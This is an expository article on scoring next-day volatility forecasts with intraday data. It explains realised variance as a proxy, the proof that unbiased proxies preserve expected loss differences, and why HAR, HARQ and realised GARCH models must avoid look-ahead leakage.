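# Judging one-day-ahead volatility forecasts with intraday data: what may enter the forecast and what may enter the evaluation

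## Volatility, realised variance and the two uses of intraday data

Volatility is how much the price of a financial asset varies over a given period. Banks, funds and traders need volatility forecasts to price options, allocate money between assets and estimate how much they could lose. The forecasts considered here are issued at the close of trading and predict how much the price will vary the next day. Many use intraday (or high-frequency) data, meaning prices recorded many times within a trading day, for example every five minutes. Once the next day is over, its intraday prices are used to score the forecast. Intraday data can therefore be used both to make a forecast and to score it, and whether this is circular depends on when each price became available.

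### Returns and why they cluster

Analysts work more often with returns, the relative changes in a price, than with prices. The usual version is the log return, which Cont (2005), in *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets*, defines as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old one. A rise from 100 to 101 gives a log return of 0.995 per cent, close to the ordinary 1 per cent. Log returns are convenient because they add up over successive intervals, so the return for a day is exactly the sum of the returns within it.

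The direction of daily returns is close to unpredictable, because traders who spot a pattern exploit it and so remove it. The size of returns is more predictable. Cont cites Benoit Mandelbrot's observation that large price moves, up or down, are usually followed by large moves, and small moves by small ones. The correlation between one day's return and a later day's is near zero, but the correlation between their absolute values is positive and fades slowly, over several weeks. This pattern, called volatility clustering, appears across asset classes and periods. Its causes are less settled. Cont reviews several candidates, including news that arrives at different rates and traders who switch between following trends and betting on fundamental value, but notes that many simulated markets are so complex that it is hard to tell which ingredient produces the clustering.

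Volatility can be forecast because it clusters, so a turbulent day is probably followed by another. Robert Engle modelled this pattern in 1982 with ARCH, which earned him half of the 2003 Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel. Bollerslev (1986) extended ARCH to GARCH in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*. GARCH sets tomorrow's variance equal to a constant plus a fraction of today's variance plus a fraction of today's squared return. In estimates on stock returns, the two fractions usually add up to nearly one, so a burst of volatility fades slowly.

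### Why nobody sees the target

A GARCH model forecasts the conditional variance of tomorrow's return, σ²_{t+1}, which is the variance of that return given the information set F_t. F_t contains everything known at the close of day t, the forecast origin: past daily returns, intraday prices up to that close, and any other variable already published. The conditional variance describes the spread of returns that were possible as the market closed on day t, so it cannot be measured directly the next day, as a temperature can.

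Only one of those outcomes then happens. Suppose the return on day t+1 is 0.1 per cent. It could come from a quiet day, when returns of half a per cent were typical, or from a volatile one, when moves of 2 per cent were normal but the price happened to finish near where it began. This is why Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calls the variable of interest "unobservable, even ex post". Patton names other targets with the same problem, such as the true, rather than announced, rate of inflation and the probability of default.

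The oldest remedy is to square the daily return. If the expected return is zero, the expected squared return given F_t is exactly the conditional variance. Assuming a zero expected return is harmless over one day. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2003), in *Modeling and Forecasting Realized Volatility*, consider an asset whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent and a mean of 0.1 per cent, which is a very high 25 per cent a year. Even then, the squared mean is a hundredth of the variance.

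The squared return is right on average, but it is a noisy measure of any single day's variance. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, write the return as r = σz, where z is a random shock with mean zero and variance one. The squared return is then σ²z², and z² varies far more from day to day than σ² does. If z follows the normal distribution, the squared return is less than half the true variance on more than half of all days, and more than twice the true variance on about one day in six. Earlier researchers had dismissed some forecasts as nearly worthless because they explained so little of the squared returns. Those forecasts looked good once Andersen and Bollerslev measured the outcome from intraday prices of two exchange rates.

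### What a price path accumulates

Intraday prices help because a day contains much more than its two end points. Imagine a price that moves continuously, with a variance that may itself change from minute to minute. Adding up that variance over the whole day gives the integrated variance. Real prices also jump, for instance when a central bank surprises the market, and the quadratic variation of the day is its integrated variance plus the squares of its jumps. A day with integrated variance of 0.80 and one jump of 0.5 per cent has a quadratic variation of 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05. (The units are squared per cent, here and below.)

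Quadratic variation and conditional variance are easy to confuse. Suppose that at the close of day t a court ruling is due the next morning. The ruling is equally likely to be dull, giving the next day a quadratic variation of 0.5, or a shock, giving it 2.5. The conditional variance is the average, 1.5, so even a perfect forecast of it will miss the next day's quadratic variation by 1. *Parametric and Nonparametric Volatility Measurement* (Andersen, Bollerslev and Diebold, 2002) also separates the two, with one term for the variability a path showed after the fact and another for the volatility one could expect beforehand.

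The link between them is an average. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues, in the 2003 paper, prove that the conditional variance equals the expected quadratic variation given F_t, provided that the expected return over the day is already fixed given F_t. They also show how to approximate quadratic variation from data. Cut the day into m intervals, take the return over each, square the returns and add them up:

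RV_{t+1} = r²_{t+1,1} + r²_{t+1,2} + … + r²_{t+1,m}

This sum is the realised variance (RV), which approaches the quadratic variation as the intervals shrink. Some papers call RV realised volatility, while others use that name for its square root. A "realised measure" is any estimate of a day's price variation computed from intraday data.

This limit can be reached only in theory. Markets do not record prices continuously, and bid-ask spreads, minimum price steps and other trading frictions make recorded prices differ from underlying ones, a gap researchers call microstructure noise. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues therefore describe quadratic variation as "an abstraction that, strictly speaking, cannot be observed", and for their exchange rates they used thirty-minute returns as a compromise between precision and noise. Five-minute returns are also common; they give 288 intervals a day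 in a market that trades around the clock and 78 in a six-and-a-half-hour stock market session.

### One small day

Suppose a day has five intraday returns: 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2 per cent. They add up to zero, so the price closes where it started and the squared daily return is 0. The squared intraday returns are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, which add up to a realised variance of 0.90, equivalent to a daily standard deviation of about 0.95 per cent.

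The arithmetic behind the gap is short. The square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus twice the product of every pair. Here the pairs add up to −0.45, so the squared daily return is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. With the same five sizes and every sign positive, the day's return would have been 2 per cent and its square 4.0, while the realised variance would still have been 0.90. Over all 32 ways of giving those five sizes a plus or a minus, the squared daily return averages exactly 0.90. So if the signs are random the two measures agree on average, and what the squared return adds is the luck of the signs. (Signs are not quite random at very short intervals. Cont puts the exception at about twenty minutes and below, where trading frictions leave traces.)

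One such day was 7 April 2025, when the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent on a false rumour about a pause in tariffs, then fell back to close 0.2 per cent down (Choe, *U.S. stocks dip at the end of a manic Monday*, 2025). The day's high and low were 8.5 per cent apart, which had happened only 20 other times since 1962, according to ABC News' *Dow closes 349 points lower after roller coaster trading amid tariff fallout* (2025). The squared daily return was about 0.05, while the squares of the day's three large moves add up to a little over 100. The second figure is only an illustration, because it picks the turning points with hindsight whereas realised variance uses intervals fixed beforehand, but it is enough to show that 0.05 describes the day badly. In a milder case on 24 September 2026, the index turned several times between losses and gains and ended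 1.90 points lower at 7,704.13, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/24/2026* (2026).

### Proxies and losses

Since the target is out of sight, whoever scores a forecast needs a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it. The squared daily return is one proxy and realised variance is another. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, ask one thing of a proxy, that it be conditionally unbiased: its expected value, given F_t, must equal the conditional variance. In symbols, with y_{t+1} for the proxy,

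E[y_{t+1} | F_t] = σ²_{t+1}

They make no further assumption about its accuracy, so a proxy may be far off on any single day. But it must be right on average given F_t. A measure that ran too high after calm days and too low after turbulent ones could be right on average over ten years and still fail this condition, because someone at the close of day t could predict the direction of its error.

A loss function then turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Let x_t be the forecast issued at the close of day t, and y_{t+1} the proxy for day t+1. Squared error is (x_t − y_{t+1})². Another common choice is QLIKE, which is y/x − log(y/x) − 1 with subscripts dropped, and depends only on the ratio of proxy to forecast. Both losses are zero when forecast and proxy are equal.

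Let the five-return day be day t+1, and suppose two forecasters issued variance forecasts of 1.0 and 0.4 the evening before. Measured against the realised variance of 0.90, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the first forecast is better. Measured against the squared daily return of 0, the errors are 1.00 and 0.16, so the second is better. The loss difference, which is one forecast's loss minus its rival's on the same day, changes sign only because the proxy changed. One day proves little with either proxy, so researchers average loss differences over hundreds of days and test, usually with the Diebold–Mariano test, whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

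### The timeline

The order of events is the same every day.

| Moment | Information | What the forecaster and the evaluator do |
|---|---|---|
| Close of day t | F_t: everything up to this close | The forecaster issues x_t, the forecast for day t+1 |
| During day t+1 | New prices arrive every few seconds | x_t stays as it is |
| Close of day t+1 | F_{t+1}: F_t plus everything from day t+1 | The evaluator scores x_t with RV_{t+1}; the forecaster adds RV_{t+1} to the history and issues x_{t+1}, the forecast for day t+2 |
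| Close of day t+2 | F_{t+2} | The evaluator scores x_{t+1} with RV_{t+2} |

The realised variance of day t+1 has two uses at that day's close. It is the outcome for evaluating the forecast already made for t+1, and it is an input to the forecast for t+2. In the small example, 0.90 is first compared with the forecasts 1.0 and 0.4, then enters the calculation for day t+2. In a spreadsheet, the same number appears in the outcome column and, one row down, in the predictor column. This repetition is harmless because the same day's realised variance never appears in both columns of one row.

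If x_t contains RV_{t+1}, or anything computed from it, information from after the forecast origin has leaked into the forecast. In the extreme case, the "forecast" simply equals RV_{t+1}. It would have zero error every day, but nobody could have issued it at the forecast origin.

Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, define a forecast as any quantity that can be computed from F_t, so it may use high-frequency data even though its target is a whole day. They let the evaluation also use the information that F_{t+1} adds, including the intraday prices of the day being forecast. They justify this by the unbiasedness condition above, under which the proxy's error averages out regardless of what the forecaster knew at the close of day t.

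Different rules should govern which data may enter a forecast and which may enter its score. An error in today's realised variance does different damage to a forecast built on it than to the score of yesterday's forecast. Some loss functions rank forecasts wrongly even when realised variance is an unbiased proxy for the true variance, and microstructure noise can make it biased.

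## Why data from after the forecast date can judge the forecast

Intraday prices from day t+1 can be used to judge a forecast x_t issued at the close of day t if two conditions hold. First, x_t is a function of F_t. Second, the proxy y_{t+1} is available by the close of day t+1 and is conditionally unbiased, meaning that its expected value given F_t is σ²_{t+1}.

Both conditions are weak. A constant forecast of 1.0 meets the condition on forecasts because it uses no data, and a proxy can meet its condition despite large errors on individual days. The forecast can use only information available by the close of day t, but the proxy can use later data as long as it is right on average given F_t.

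Holzmann and Klar prove in part (i) of their Theorem 2 that these conditions suffice. They start from the squared daily return, which has the right conditional mean if the expected return is zero. Replacing it with any other proxy that meets the condition leaves the expected loss difference between two forecasts unchanged.

### Two tangents to one curve

The proof needs a loss function of a particular form. Take a strictly convex function φ, which is a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and let φ′(x) be its slope at x. The loss is

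L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

The loss is the height of the curve φ above its tangent at the forecast x, measured at the point y. It is zero when y equals x and grows as y moves away in either direction. Choosing φ(u) = u² gives squared error, and φ(u) = −log u gives QLIKE. Absolute error does not have this form.

Now let w be a rival forecast for the same day. Its loss is the height of the same curve above a different tangent, the one drawn at w. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the curve and leaves the gap between two straight lines:

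L(x, y) − L(w, y) = [φ(w) − φ(x) + xφ′(x) − wφ′(w)] + [φ′(w) − φ′(x)] · y

If A is the first bracket and B the second, the loss difference is A + By, where A and B depend only on the two forecasts. The difference is therefore linear in the proxy y, although each loss alone is a curved function of it.

(Holzmann and Klar print the first bracket as φ(w)(1 − w) − φ(x)(1 − x), which is a slip. For squared error with x = 1 and w = 2, the printed version comes to −4, while direct calculation, (1 − y)² − (2 − y)² = 2y − 3, gives −3. Their later formula for ratios of moments has the correct constant. The theorem survives, because its proof depends only on the term that multiplies y.)

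The last step is to take the expected value given F_t. Both forecasts are functions of F_t, so A and B are already fixed at the close of day t and can come outside the expectation:

E[L(x_t, y_{t+1}) − L(w_t, y_{t+1}) | F_t] = A_t + B_t · E[y_{t+1} | F_t] = A_t + B_t · σ²_{t+1}

The right-hand side does not depend on the evaluator's choice of proxy, so the squared return and the realised variance give the same result, as would the conditional variance itself if it were observable. Since the equality holds at every close, it also holds on average over all days.

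If x_t contained information from day t+1, A and B would move together with y and could not be taken outside the expectation. If the proxy's conditional mean were wrong by b, the expected loss difference would shift by B_t · b. The algebra does not use the requirement that the proxy exist by the close of day t+1, which only ensures that the evaluator can score the forecast that evening. A measure computed a week later from corrected price records would serve equally well, provided its mean given F_t were right.

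### Forecasts of 1 and 2

Suppose tomorrow's conditional variance is 1.2, one forecaster predicts 1, another predicts 2, and the loss is squared error. Scored against the true value, the losses are 0.04 and 0.64, so the loss difference is −0.6, which favours the forecast of 1.

The same two forecasts can also be scored with a deliberately bad proxy, which equals 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Its mean is 1.2, so it qualifies, even though it is always at least 0.8 away from the target. The loss is smaller by 1 for the forecast of 2 when the proxy is 2, and smaller by 3 for the forecast of 1 when the proxy is 0. The expected loss of the forecast of 1 minus that of the forecast of 2 is therefore 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, the same as before.

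Under this proxy, the worse forecast has the lower loss on three days out of five, so an evaluator who counted the days each forecaster won would choose the wrong one. The theorem covers only the average loss difference, because only the average is linear in y.

The same two forecasts fare as follows under four proxies.

| Proxy | Expected loss of the forecast of 1 | Expected loss of the forecast of 2 | Difference |
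|---|---|---|---|
| The conditional variance itself | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.60 |
| Realised variance from 78 returns | 0.08 | 0.68 | −0.60 |
| 2 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | −0.60 |
| Squared daily return | 2.92 | 3.52 | −0.60 |

The rows for realised variance and the squared return assume normally distributed returns and constant variance within the day. Under these assumptions, Patton derives an expected squared error around the conditional variance of 2σ⁴ for the squared return and 2σ⁴/m for realised variance from m intervals. This noise adds the same amount to the expected losses of both forecasts, so it cancels in the difference.

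The proxy's noise does not cancel in the losses themselves, and Patton warns that a proxy raises expected loss even where it does not distort the ranking of forecasts. Of the 2.92 in the bottom row, 2.88 comes from the squared return and 0.04 from the forecast. Researchers therefore cannot tell which of two models is better by comparing one study's loss, computed with squared returns, with another's, computed with realised variance.

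QLIKE behaves the same way. For the forecasts of 1 and 2, its loss difference is y/2 − log 2, which has an expected value of about −0.09 under every unbiased proxy. If the price closes where it began, the squared return is 0, and QLIKE is infinite for both forecasts because it contains the logarithm of the proxy. The loss difference is still finite, at −log 2. Patton writes the loss as log x + y/x, which leaves out the logarithm of the proxy and gives the same differences.

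*On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models* (Laurent, Rombouts and Violante, 2009) separates three rankings of forecasts: by expected loss against the true variance, by expected loss against a proxy, and by average loss in a sample. The first two agree by the theorem, but the third may still be wrong by chance. Over five independent days with the bad proxy above, the forecast of 2 has about a one-in-three chance of having the lower average loss. A less noisy proxy makes a wrong ranking less likely because it lowers the variance of the loss difference, as part (ii) of the theorem proves.

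The equality also holds within each kind of day, which matters when neither forecaster is always better. Suppose the conditional variance is 1.2 on nine days out of ten and 3 on the tenth, while one forecaster always predicts 1 and the other always predicts 2. The expected loss of the first forecast minus that of the second is −0.6 on a calm day and +3 on a turbulent one, an average of −0.24. In Holzmann and Klar's terms, the forecast of 1 dominates unconditionally because it is better on average, but not conditionally, because on some days everyone at the close of day t should prefer the forecast of 2. Using an unbiased proxy for the variance changes neither conclusion.

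### Is the procedure circular?

A HAR forecast is a weighted combination of past realised variances, and the evaluator then scores it against realised variance. A natural objection is that the same kind of number seems to be used both to make the forecast and to judge it.

Each day's realised variance is used to score that day's forecast before it is used in making the next one. This removes the simplest version of the worry, that a forecast is scored on data it has already used. The procedure is called walk-forward evaluation and is usual in the field. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses it with a forecast origin that rolls forward through the sample, and *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) uses it to pair each firm's daily realised variance with the forecast for that day.

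Model parameters must be estimated only from information available when the forecast is made, and the same limit applies to the data that enter the forecast. In an example, Holzmann and Klar simulate 1,500 days and forecast from a moving window of 500 days, which leaves 1,000 forecasts to score. Parameters estimated from all 1,500 days would contain information about the days being forecast.

Even when the evaluation data come from after the forecast date, the choice of proxy may seem to favour one model. Li and Patton (2017), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Accuracy using High Frequency Data*, open by comparing a GARCH model estimated on daily returns with a HAR model estimated on five-minute realised variances. If five-minute realised variance is also the proxy, HAR may seem to have an advantage because it was fitted to the same measure. Their general concern is that a good forecast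 of the proxy may be a poor forecast of the target.

An unbiased proxy gives HAR no such advantage in expectation. Replacing realised variance with the squared daily return, which GARCH uses as its input, would not change the expected loss difference between the two models. The worry is justified when errors in realised variance persist. If trading frictions made it 0.3 too high every day, HAR would learn to forecast the inflated number and would score better for doing so. In the example with forecasts of 1 and 2, a bias of 0.3 changes the loss difference from −0.6 to zero.

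The proxy must be unbiased given F_t, which rules out an error that recurs every day, because the forecaster could predict it at the close of day t. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, defend this condition by arguing that without it, one could predict the average measurement error from information already available. The evaluation is therefore not circular, since tomorrow's data cannot enter the forecast and the forecaster cannot exploit the proxy's errors. If the expected return is close to zero and both proxies cover the same hours, average loss differences computed with realised variance and with squared returns should agree up to sampling error. A gap too large to be chance suggests that a proxy is biased.

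The data that enter the forecast need not meet a comparable requirement. Li and Patton take them "as is". A HAR model fed with one-minute realised variance and another fed with five-minute realised variance count as two different forecasts, and neither has to approximate an ideal model that uses the true variance. A poor input will probably make the forecast worse, and the score will reflect that, whereas a biased proxy makes the score itself wrong.

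### Forecasters who know less

One forecaster may have only daily returns while a rival has every trade. Call the smaller information set G_t. Anything that can be computed from G_t can also be computed from F_t, so both forecasts are functions of F_t and the proof covers them without changes. The proof does not require either forecaster to use all of F_t or to use it well.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that if two forecasters both make the best possible use of their data, the one with the larger information set has the lower expected loss, unless their forecasts coincide. Suppose the intraday record of day t reveals whether tomorrow's conditional variance is 0.8 or 1.6, and the two cases are equally likely. If daily returns give no indication of which case holds, the best forecast from daily returns alone is 1.2. The forecaster with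 intraday data forecasts the correct value, 0.8 or 1.6, and has an expected squared error that is lower by 0.4² = 0.16 in both cases, whichever unbiased proxy is used to score the forecasts.

The forecast of 1.2 is nevertheless perfect given what the forecaster knew. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) relies on the same result for any information set contained in F_t. Extra data do not help a forecaster who misuses them. A forecaster who overreacts to the intraday record, issuing 0.2 in the quiet case and 2.2 in the turbulent one, misses the target by 0.6 each time, while a forecast of 1.2 misses by only 0.4.

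F_t has to include everything that any of the competing forecasters knew, and the proxy has to be unbiased given all of it. Suppose the conditional variance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.6, and the proxy averages 1.0 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The proxy looks unbiased to someone who has only daily returns and cannot tell the two cases apart, because both the proxy and the variance average 1.2 overall. Now compare a forecaster who correctly forecasts 0.8 or 1.6 with one who always forecasts 1.2. In each case their forecasts are equally far from the proxy's average, so the evaluator would report a tie and miss the first forecaster's true advantage of 0.16 in expected squared error. A proxy that is unbiased given F_t is also unbiased given any smaller part of that information, but the reverse does not hold. Adding a forecaster with a new source of data, such as option prices,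 therefore makes the requirement on the proxy stricter, even if the proxy has not changed.

### What a proxy stands in for

The theorem is compatible with two views of evaluation. Holzmann and Klar treat the daily return as the outcome, which everyone observes at the close of day t+1. The target is a feature of the return's distribution, its expected square given F_t, and realised variance is a further observation, available at the same time, that is more informative about that feature. Patton treats the conditional variance as the true outcome, which is never observed, and both the squared return and realised variance as imperfect measures of it.

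For forecasts of the conditional variance, scored with a loss of the tangent form, both views give the same expected loss difference, A_t + B_t · σ²_{t+1}. Hoga and Dimitriadis show how to move from one view to the other. They take the squared return as the variable of interest, but note that realised variance need not be close to it, because the two can be separate unbiased estimates of the same conditional variance. Treating them as separate estimates is more natural for the five-return day, when the squared return was 0 and the realised variance was 0.90, since it would be odd to call 0.90 a mismeasurement of 0.

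The views differ on which loss is the true one. If the return is the outcome, the forecast of 1 in the table has a true expected loss of 2.92, and using realised variance lowers that figure without changing the gap between this forecast and its rival. If the conditional variance is the outcome, the true loss is 0.04 and every proxy inflates it.

Patton requires a loss function to rank two forecasts the same way when a proxy replaces the conditional variance. Hoga and Dimitriadis also require the expected loss difference itself to stay the same, which they call exact robustness. They reason that if only the ranking were preserved, the proxy could shrink a large gap between two forecasts to one so small that a finite sample might not reveal it. They prove that the same loss functions meet both requirements, so the stronger one does not narrow the choice of loss function.

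The idea that the target is hidden extends more easily to other targets. Li and Patton target the integrated variance of day t+1, which, unlike the conditional variance, is still uncertain at the close of day t. Patton notes that the results carry over to expected integrated variance if realised variance is an unbiased estimate of it, and similarly to quadratic variation when prices jump. In the court ruling example, quadratic variation y is either 0.5 or 2.5. The loss of the 1.5 forecast minus the loss of a rival forecast of 1 is 1.25 − y, which is +0.75 after a dull ruling and −1.25 after a shock. The average is −0.25, the same as when both forecasts are scored against 1.5.

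Exact unbiasedness is hard to verify, however. Li and Patton consider it plausible for realised variance in some applications, but unlikely for measures designed to exclude jumps or for ratios such as realised correlation. They therefore offer a different justification. Their true hypothesis is that two forecasts are equally good when judged against the target, and their proxy hypothesis is that the forecasts are equally good when judged against the proxy. Only the proxy hypothesis can be tested directly, but the test also works for the true hypothesis if replacing the target with the proxy changes the expected loss difference by an amount that is small relative to the test's sampling error.

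How small the change must be depends on the number of forecasts. Suppose using the proxy in place of the true volatility moves the expected loss difference by 0.01, and the loss differences have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent from day to day. Over 1,000 days the test statistic shifts by about 0.3, which rarely matters when the usual threshold is 1.96. Over 100,000 days it shifts by about 3.2, enough to make one forecast look significantly better when the two are equally good. Li and Patton give conditions under which the proxy's error shrinks fast enough as prices become available at shorter intervals. Their argument allows slightly biased proxies and losses outside the tangent form, such as absolute error, but it requires a precise proxy. It therefore does not cover the squared daily return, whose error does not shrink however often the market records prices. The exact theorem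 still justifies using that proxy.

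## How the same intraday history is used to generate forecasts

At the close of day t, a forecaster has a realised variance for every past day, including the one that has just ended. The most common way to turn this record into a forecast is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Corsi (2009) proposed in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*. It is a linear regression on three predictors:

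x_t = β0 + β1 · RV_t + β2 · RVW_t + β3 · RVM_t

RVW_t is the average realised variance over the last five trading days and RVM_t is the average over the last 22, both including day t. Corsi's original version uses the square root of realised variance, and other versions use its logarithm.

Corsi motivates the three averages by pointing to dealers who trade within the day, investors who rebalance weekly, and institutions that act over months. The regression does not depend on that explanation, because volatility fades slowly and three averages can approximate this with only four coefficients, whereas a regression on each of the last 22 days would need 23. Corsi compared the two regressions for the dollar–Swiss franc rate, S&P 500 futures and US Treasury bond futures. A formal test rejected the HAR restrictions in all three markets, but HAR did clearly better on a criterion that penalises extra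 coefficients more heavily.

Bollerslev, Patton and Quaedvlieg (2016), in *Exploiting the errors*, estimate HAR for the S&P 500 from five-minute returns, and get coefficients of 0.112, 0.227, 0.490 and 0.186. Suppose realised variance was 1.0 on each of the previous 21 days and 4.0 today. The weekly average is then 1.6 and the monthly average 1.14, and the forecast is

x_t = 0.112 + 0.227 × 4.0 + 0.490 × 1.6 + 0.186 × 1.14 = 2.02

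If today's realised variance had also been 1.0, the forecast would have been 1.02. A day with realised variance 3 above normal therefore raises the next day's forecast by 1.

### The last pair the regression may use

The forecaster estimates the coefficients from training pairs, each matching the predictors at one close with the realised variance of the following day. Only pairs that are complete when the forecast is issued may be used. For a forecast issued at the close of Thursday 24 September 2026 for Friday 25 September, the latest usable pair matches the predictors at Wednesday's close with Thursday's realised variance.

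| Predictors from the close of | Realised variance to explain | Role at Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 22 September | Wednesday 23 September | Training pair |
| Wednesday 23 September | Thursday 24 September | Last admissible training pair |
| Thursday 24 September | Friday 25 September | Predictors only; they produce the forecast |

In general notation, the last admissible pair has predictors from day t−1 and a target from day t. After evaluating the forecast against Friday's realised variance, the forecaster can use that value to complete the pair in the bottom row and add the pair to the estimation sample. If the estimation window has a fixed length, the oldest pair drops out. A window of 1,000 pairs needs 1,022 days of data, because the first monthly average covers the 22 days before the first target.

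The gap widens at longer horizons. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* fits its direct regressions only to pairs whose target has already occurred, so a regression for the fifth day ahead, run on the same Thursday, would be fitted to predictors from 17 September or earlier.

Any correction to a forecast must also use only data available when the forecast is made. A linear regression sometimes gives an implausible or negative variance, and Bollerslev and colleagues replace any forecast outside the range observed in the estimation window with that window's average. This changes fewer than 0.1 per cent of their forecasts. Corsi re-estimated HAR daily on the previous 1,000 observations, but estimated the persistence parameter of a rival long-memory model on the whole sample, so the rival's forecasts used some future data. HAR still explained slightly more of the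 next day's realised volatility in all three markets.

### Noise in the predictor and noise in the proxy

Realised variance appears on both sides of the HAR regression, and it contains measurement error on both. Bollerslev and colleagues explain the consequences with a simpler regression that has only today's realised variance as a predictor. Let RV_t be the integrated variance plus an error η_t, and suppose that a fraction φ of any deviation of integrated variance from its average carries over to the next day. If the error has constant variance and is independent from day to day, the regression coefficient is

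β = φ / (1 + Var(η) / Var(IV))

where IV is the integrated variance. The error in the target, RV_{t+1}, is unpredictable and only makes the estimate of β less precise. The error in the predictor, RV_t, pulls β towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. For the S&P 500, the ordinary estimate is 0.65, while an estimator designed to remove the effect of noise gives 0.95. Under the formula, a gap that large means that the error variance is nearly half the variance of the integrated variance itself.

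The smaller coefficient is right for forecasting because the forecaster has only the noisy predictor. Suppose integrated variance has a variance of 1, φ is 0.9 and the error variance is 0.5, so β is 0.6. The table gives the expected squared error of three forecasts, first against the next day's integrated variance and then against a proxy with the same error variance.

| Forecast | Scored without noise | Scored with a noisy proxy |
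|---|---|---|
| Predictor without noise, coefficient 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Noisy predictor, coefficient 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Noisy predictor, coefficient 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

Noise in the predictor raises the error from 0.19 to 0.46 even with the best coefficient, and to 0.60 if the forecaster ignores the noise. Noise in the proxy adds 0.50 to the error in every row, so it cancels in the differences between rows, but it makes those differences more variable. For forecasts x and w, it adds 4(w − x)²Var(η) to the variance of one day's squared-error difference, or 2 for forecasts of 1 and 2. An evaluator can reduce the effect of this extra variability by averaging over more days. More days would also improve the forecaster's estimate of β, but would not recover the information about today's variance that the noise has hidden.

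HAR already partly corrects for measurement error, because errors tend to cancel in its weekly and monthly averages. The error variance of the weekly average is about a fifth of the daily one, and that of the monthly average about a twenty-second. The regression therefore shifts weight from the latest day to these older but less noisy averages, especially when the daily measure is noisy. In Corsi's estimates, the daily coefficient is 0.37 for S&P 500 futures and 0.04 for Treasury bond futures, a difference Corsi attributes to noisier measurement in the bond series.

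### Correcting for noise day by day

The formula for β assumes that the error variance is constant, but it changes greatly from day to day. Bollerslev and colleagues estimate it with the realised quarticity, which uses fourth powers of the m intraday returns:

RQ_t = (m/3) · (r⁴_{t,1} + r⁴_{t,2} + … + r⁴_{t,m})

The error variance of RV_t is approximately 2RQ_t/m. For the day with returns of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2 per cent, the realised quarticity is 0.38 and the standard error of the realised variance of 0.90 is about 0.39. A day with one return of 0.9 per cent and four of 0.15 also has a realised variance of 0.90, but its standard error is about 0.66. (The approximation is meant for many intervals, so five returns only illustrate the idea.)

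Their model, HARQ, lets the coefficient on today's realised variance fall as the estimated error grows:

x_t = β0 + (β1 + βQ · √RQ_t) · RV_t + β2 · RVW_t + β3 · RVM_t

The estimated βQ is negative. For the S&P 500, the HARQ coefficient on RV_t is 0.60 on a day with average measurement error, compared with 0.23 in HAR, which uses one compromise value for precise and imprecise days alike. In the earlier example, where realised variance jumped from 1.0 to 4.0, HARQ forecasts 3.08 if the 4.0 has average measurement error. If the error is large enough to cut the coefficient to 0.1, the forecast is 1.07. HAR forecasts 2.02 in both cases.

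On 10 October 2008 the S&P 500 fell steeply in the first minutes of trading, rose into positive territory and fell again, closing 1.2 per cent down. Realised variance was far higher than on neighbouring days and was measured much less precisely. The HARQ coefficient dropped from about 0.5 to below 0.1. The HAR forecast for the next day rose, while the HARQ forecast fell.

Bollerslev and colleagues tested HARQ on 27 stocks from the Dow Jones index. They re-estimated it each day on the previous 1,000 days and scored its forecasts from 2001 to 2013 with five-minute realised variance. On average across the stocks, HARQ's squared error was 6.5 per cent lower than HAR's, and its QLIKE was 1 per cent lower. When the estimation window grew over time instead, both losses were about 5 per cent lower than HAR's.

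HARQ improved on HAR both by discounting noisy measurements and by reacting more strongly to fairly precise ones. In the tests with the 1,000-day window, its forecasts after the noisiest 5 per cent of days had 7 per cent lower squared error than HAR's but 9 per cent higher QLIKE. Its QLIKE gain came from the other 95 per cent of days.

### Realised measures in GARCH equations

Models of the realised GARCH type replace or supplement the squared daily return in GARCH with a realised measure. In its logarithmic form, as Chang (2025) sets it out in *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index*, the model has two equations:

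log σ²_{t+1} = ω + β log σ²_t + γ log RV_t

log RV_t = ξ + φ log σ²_t + τ(z_t) + u_t

The first equation produces the forecast. The second is the measurement equation, which relates the realised measure to the conditional variance of the same day. Here z_t is the daily return divided by its conditional standard deviation, the function τ allows falls and rises in price to have different effects, and u_t is the remaining error. The constant ξ can absorb a steady bias, for example when the realised measure covers only trading hours but the daily return also covers the night. HAR has no measurement equation and forecasts whichever realised measure the forecaster supplies.

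Chang uses a later variant, realised EGARCH, which feeds u_t into the next day's variance and can include several measures at once. The measures were five-minute realised variance and a range-based measure, which uses the gap between the highest and lowest price within each interval and in theory has about a fifth of the error variance. On Nikkei 225 data from 2010 to 2017, the realised models forecast better than GARCH and two other models built on daily returns. The range-based measure predicted better than realised variance, and the two together did best. *Modeling long memory volatility using realized measures of volatility* (2016) adds the HAR averages to realised GARCH because the original version does not reproduce the slow fading of volatility.

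### A poor measure can be a good predictor

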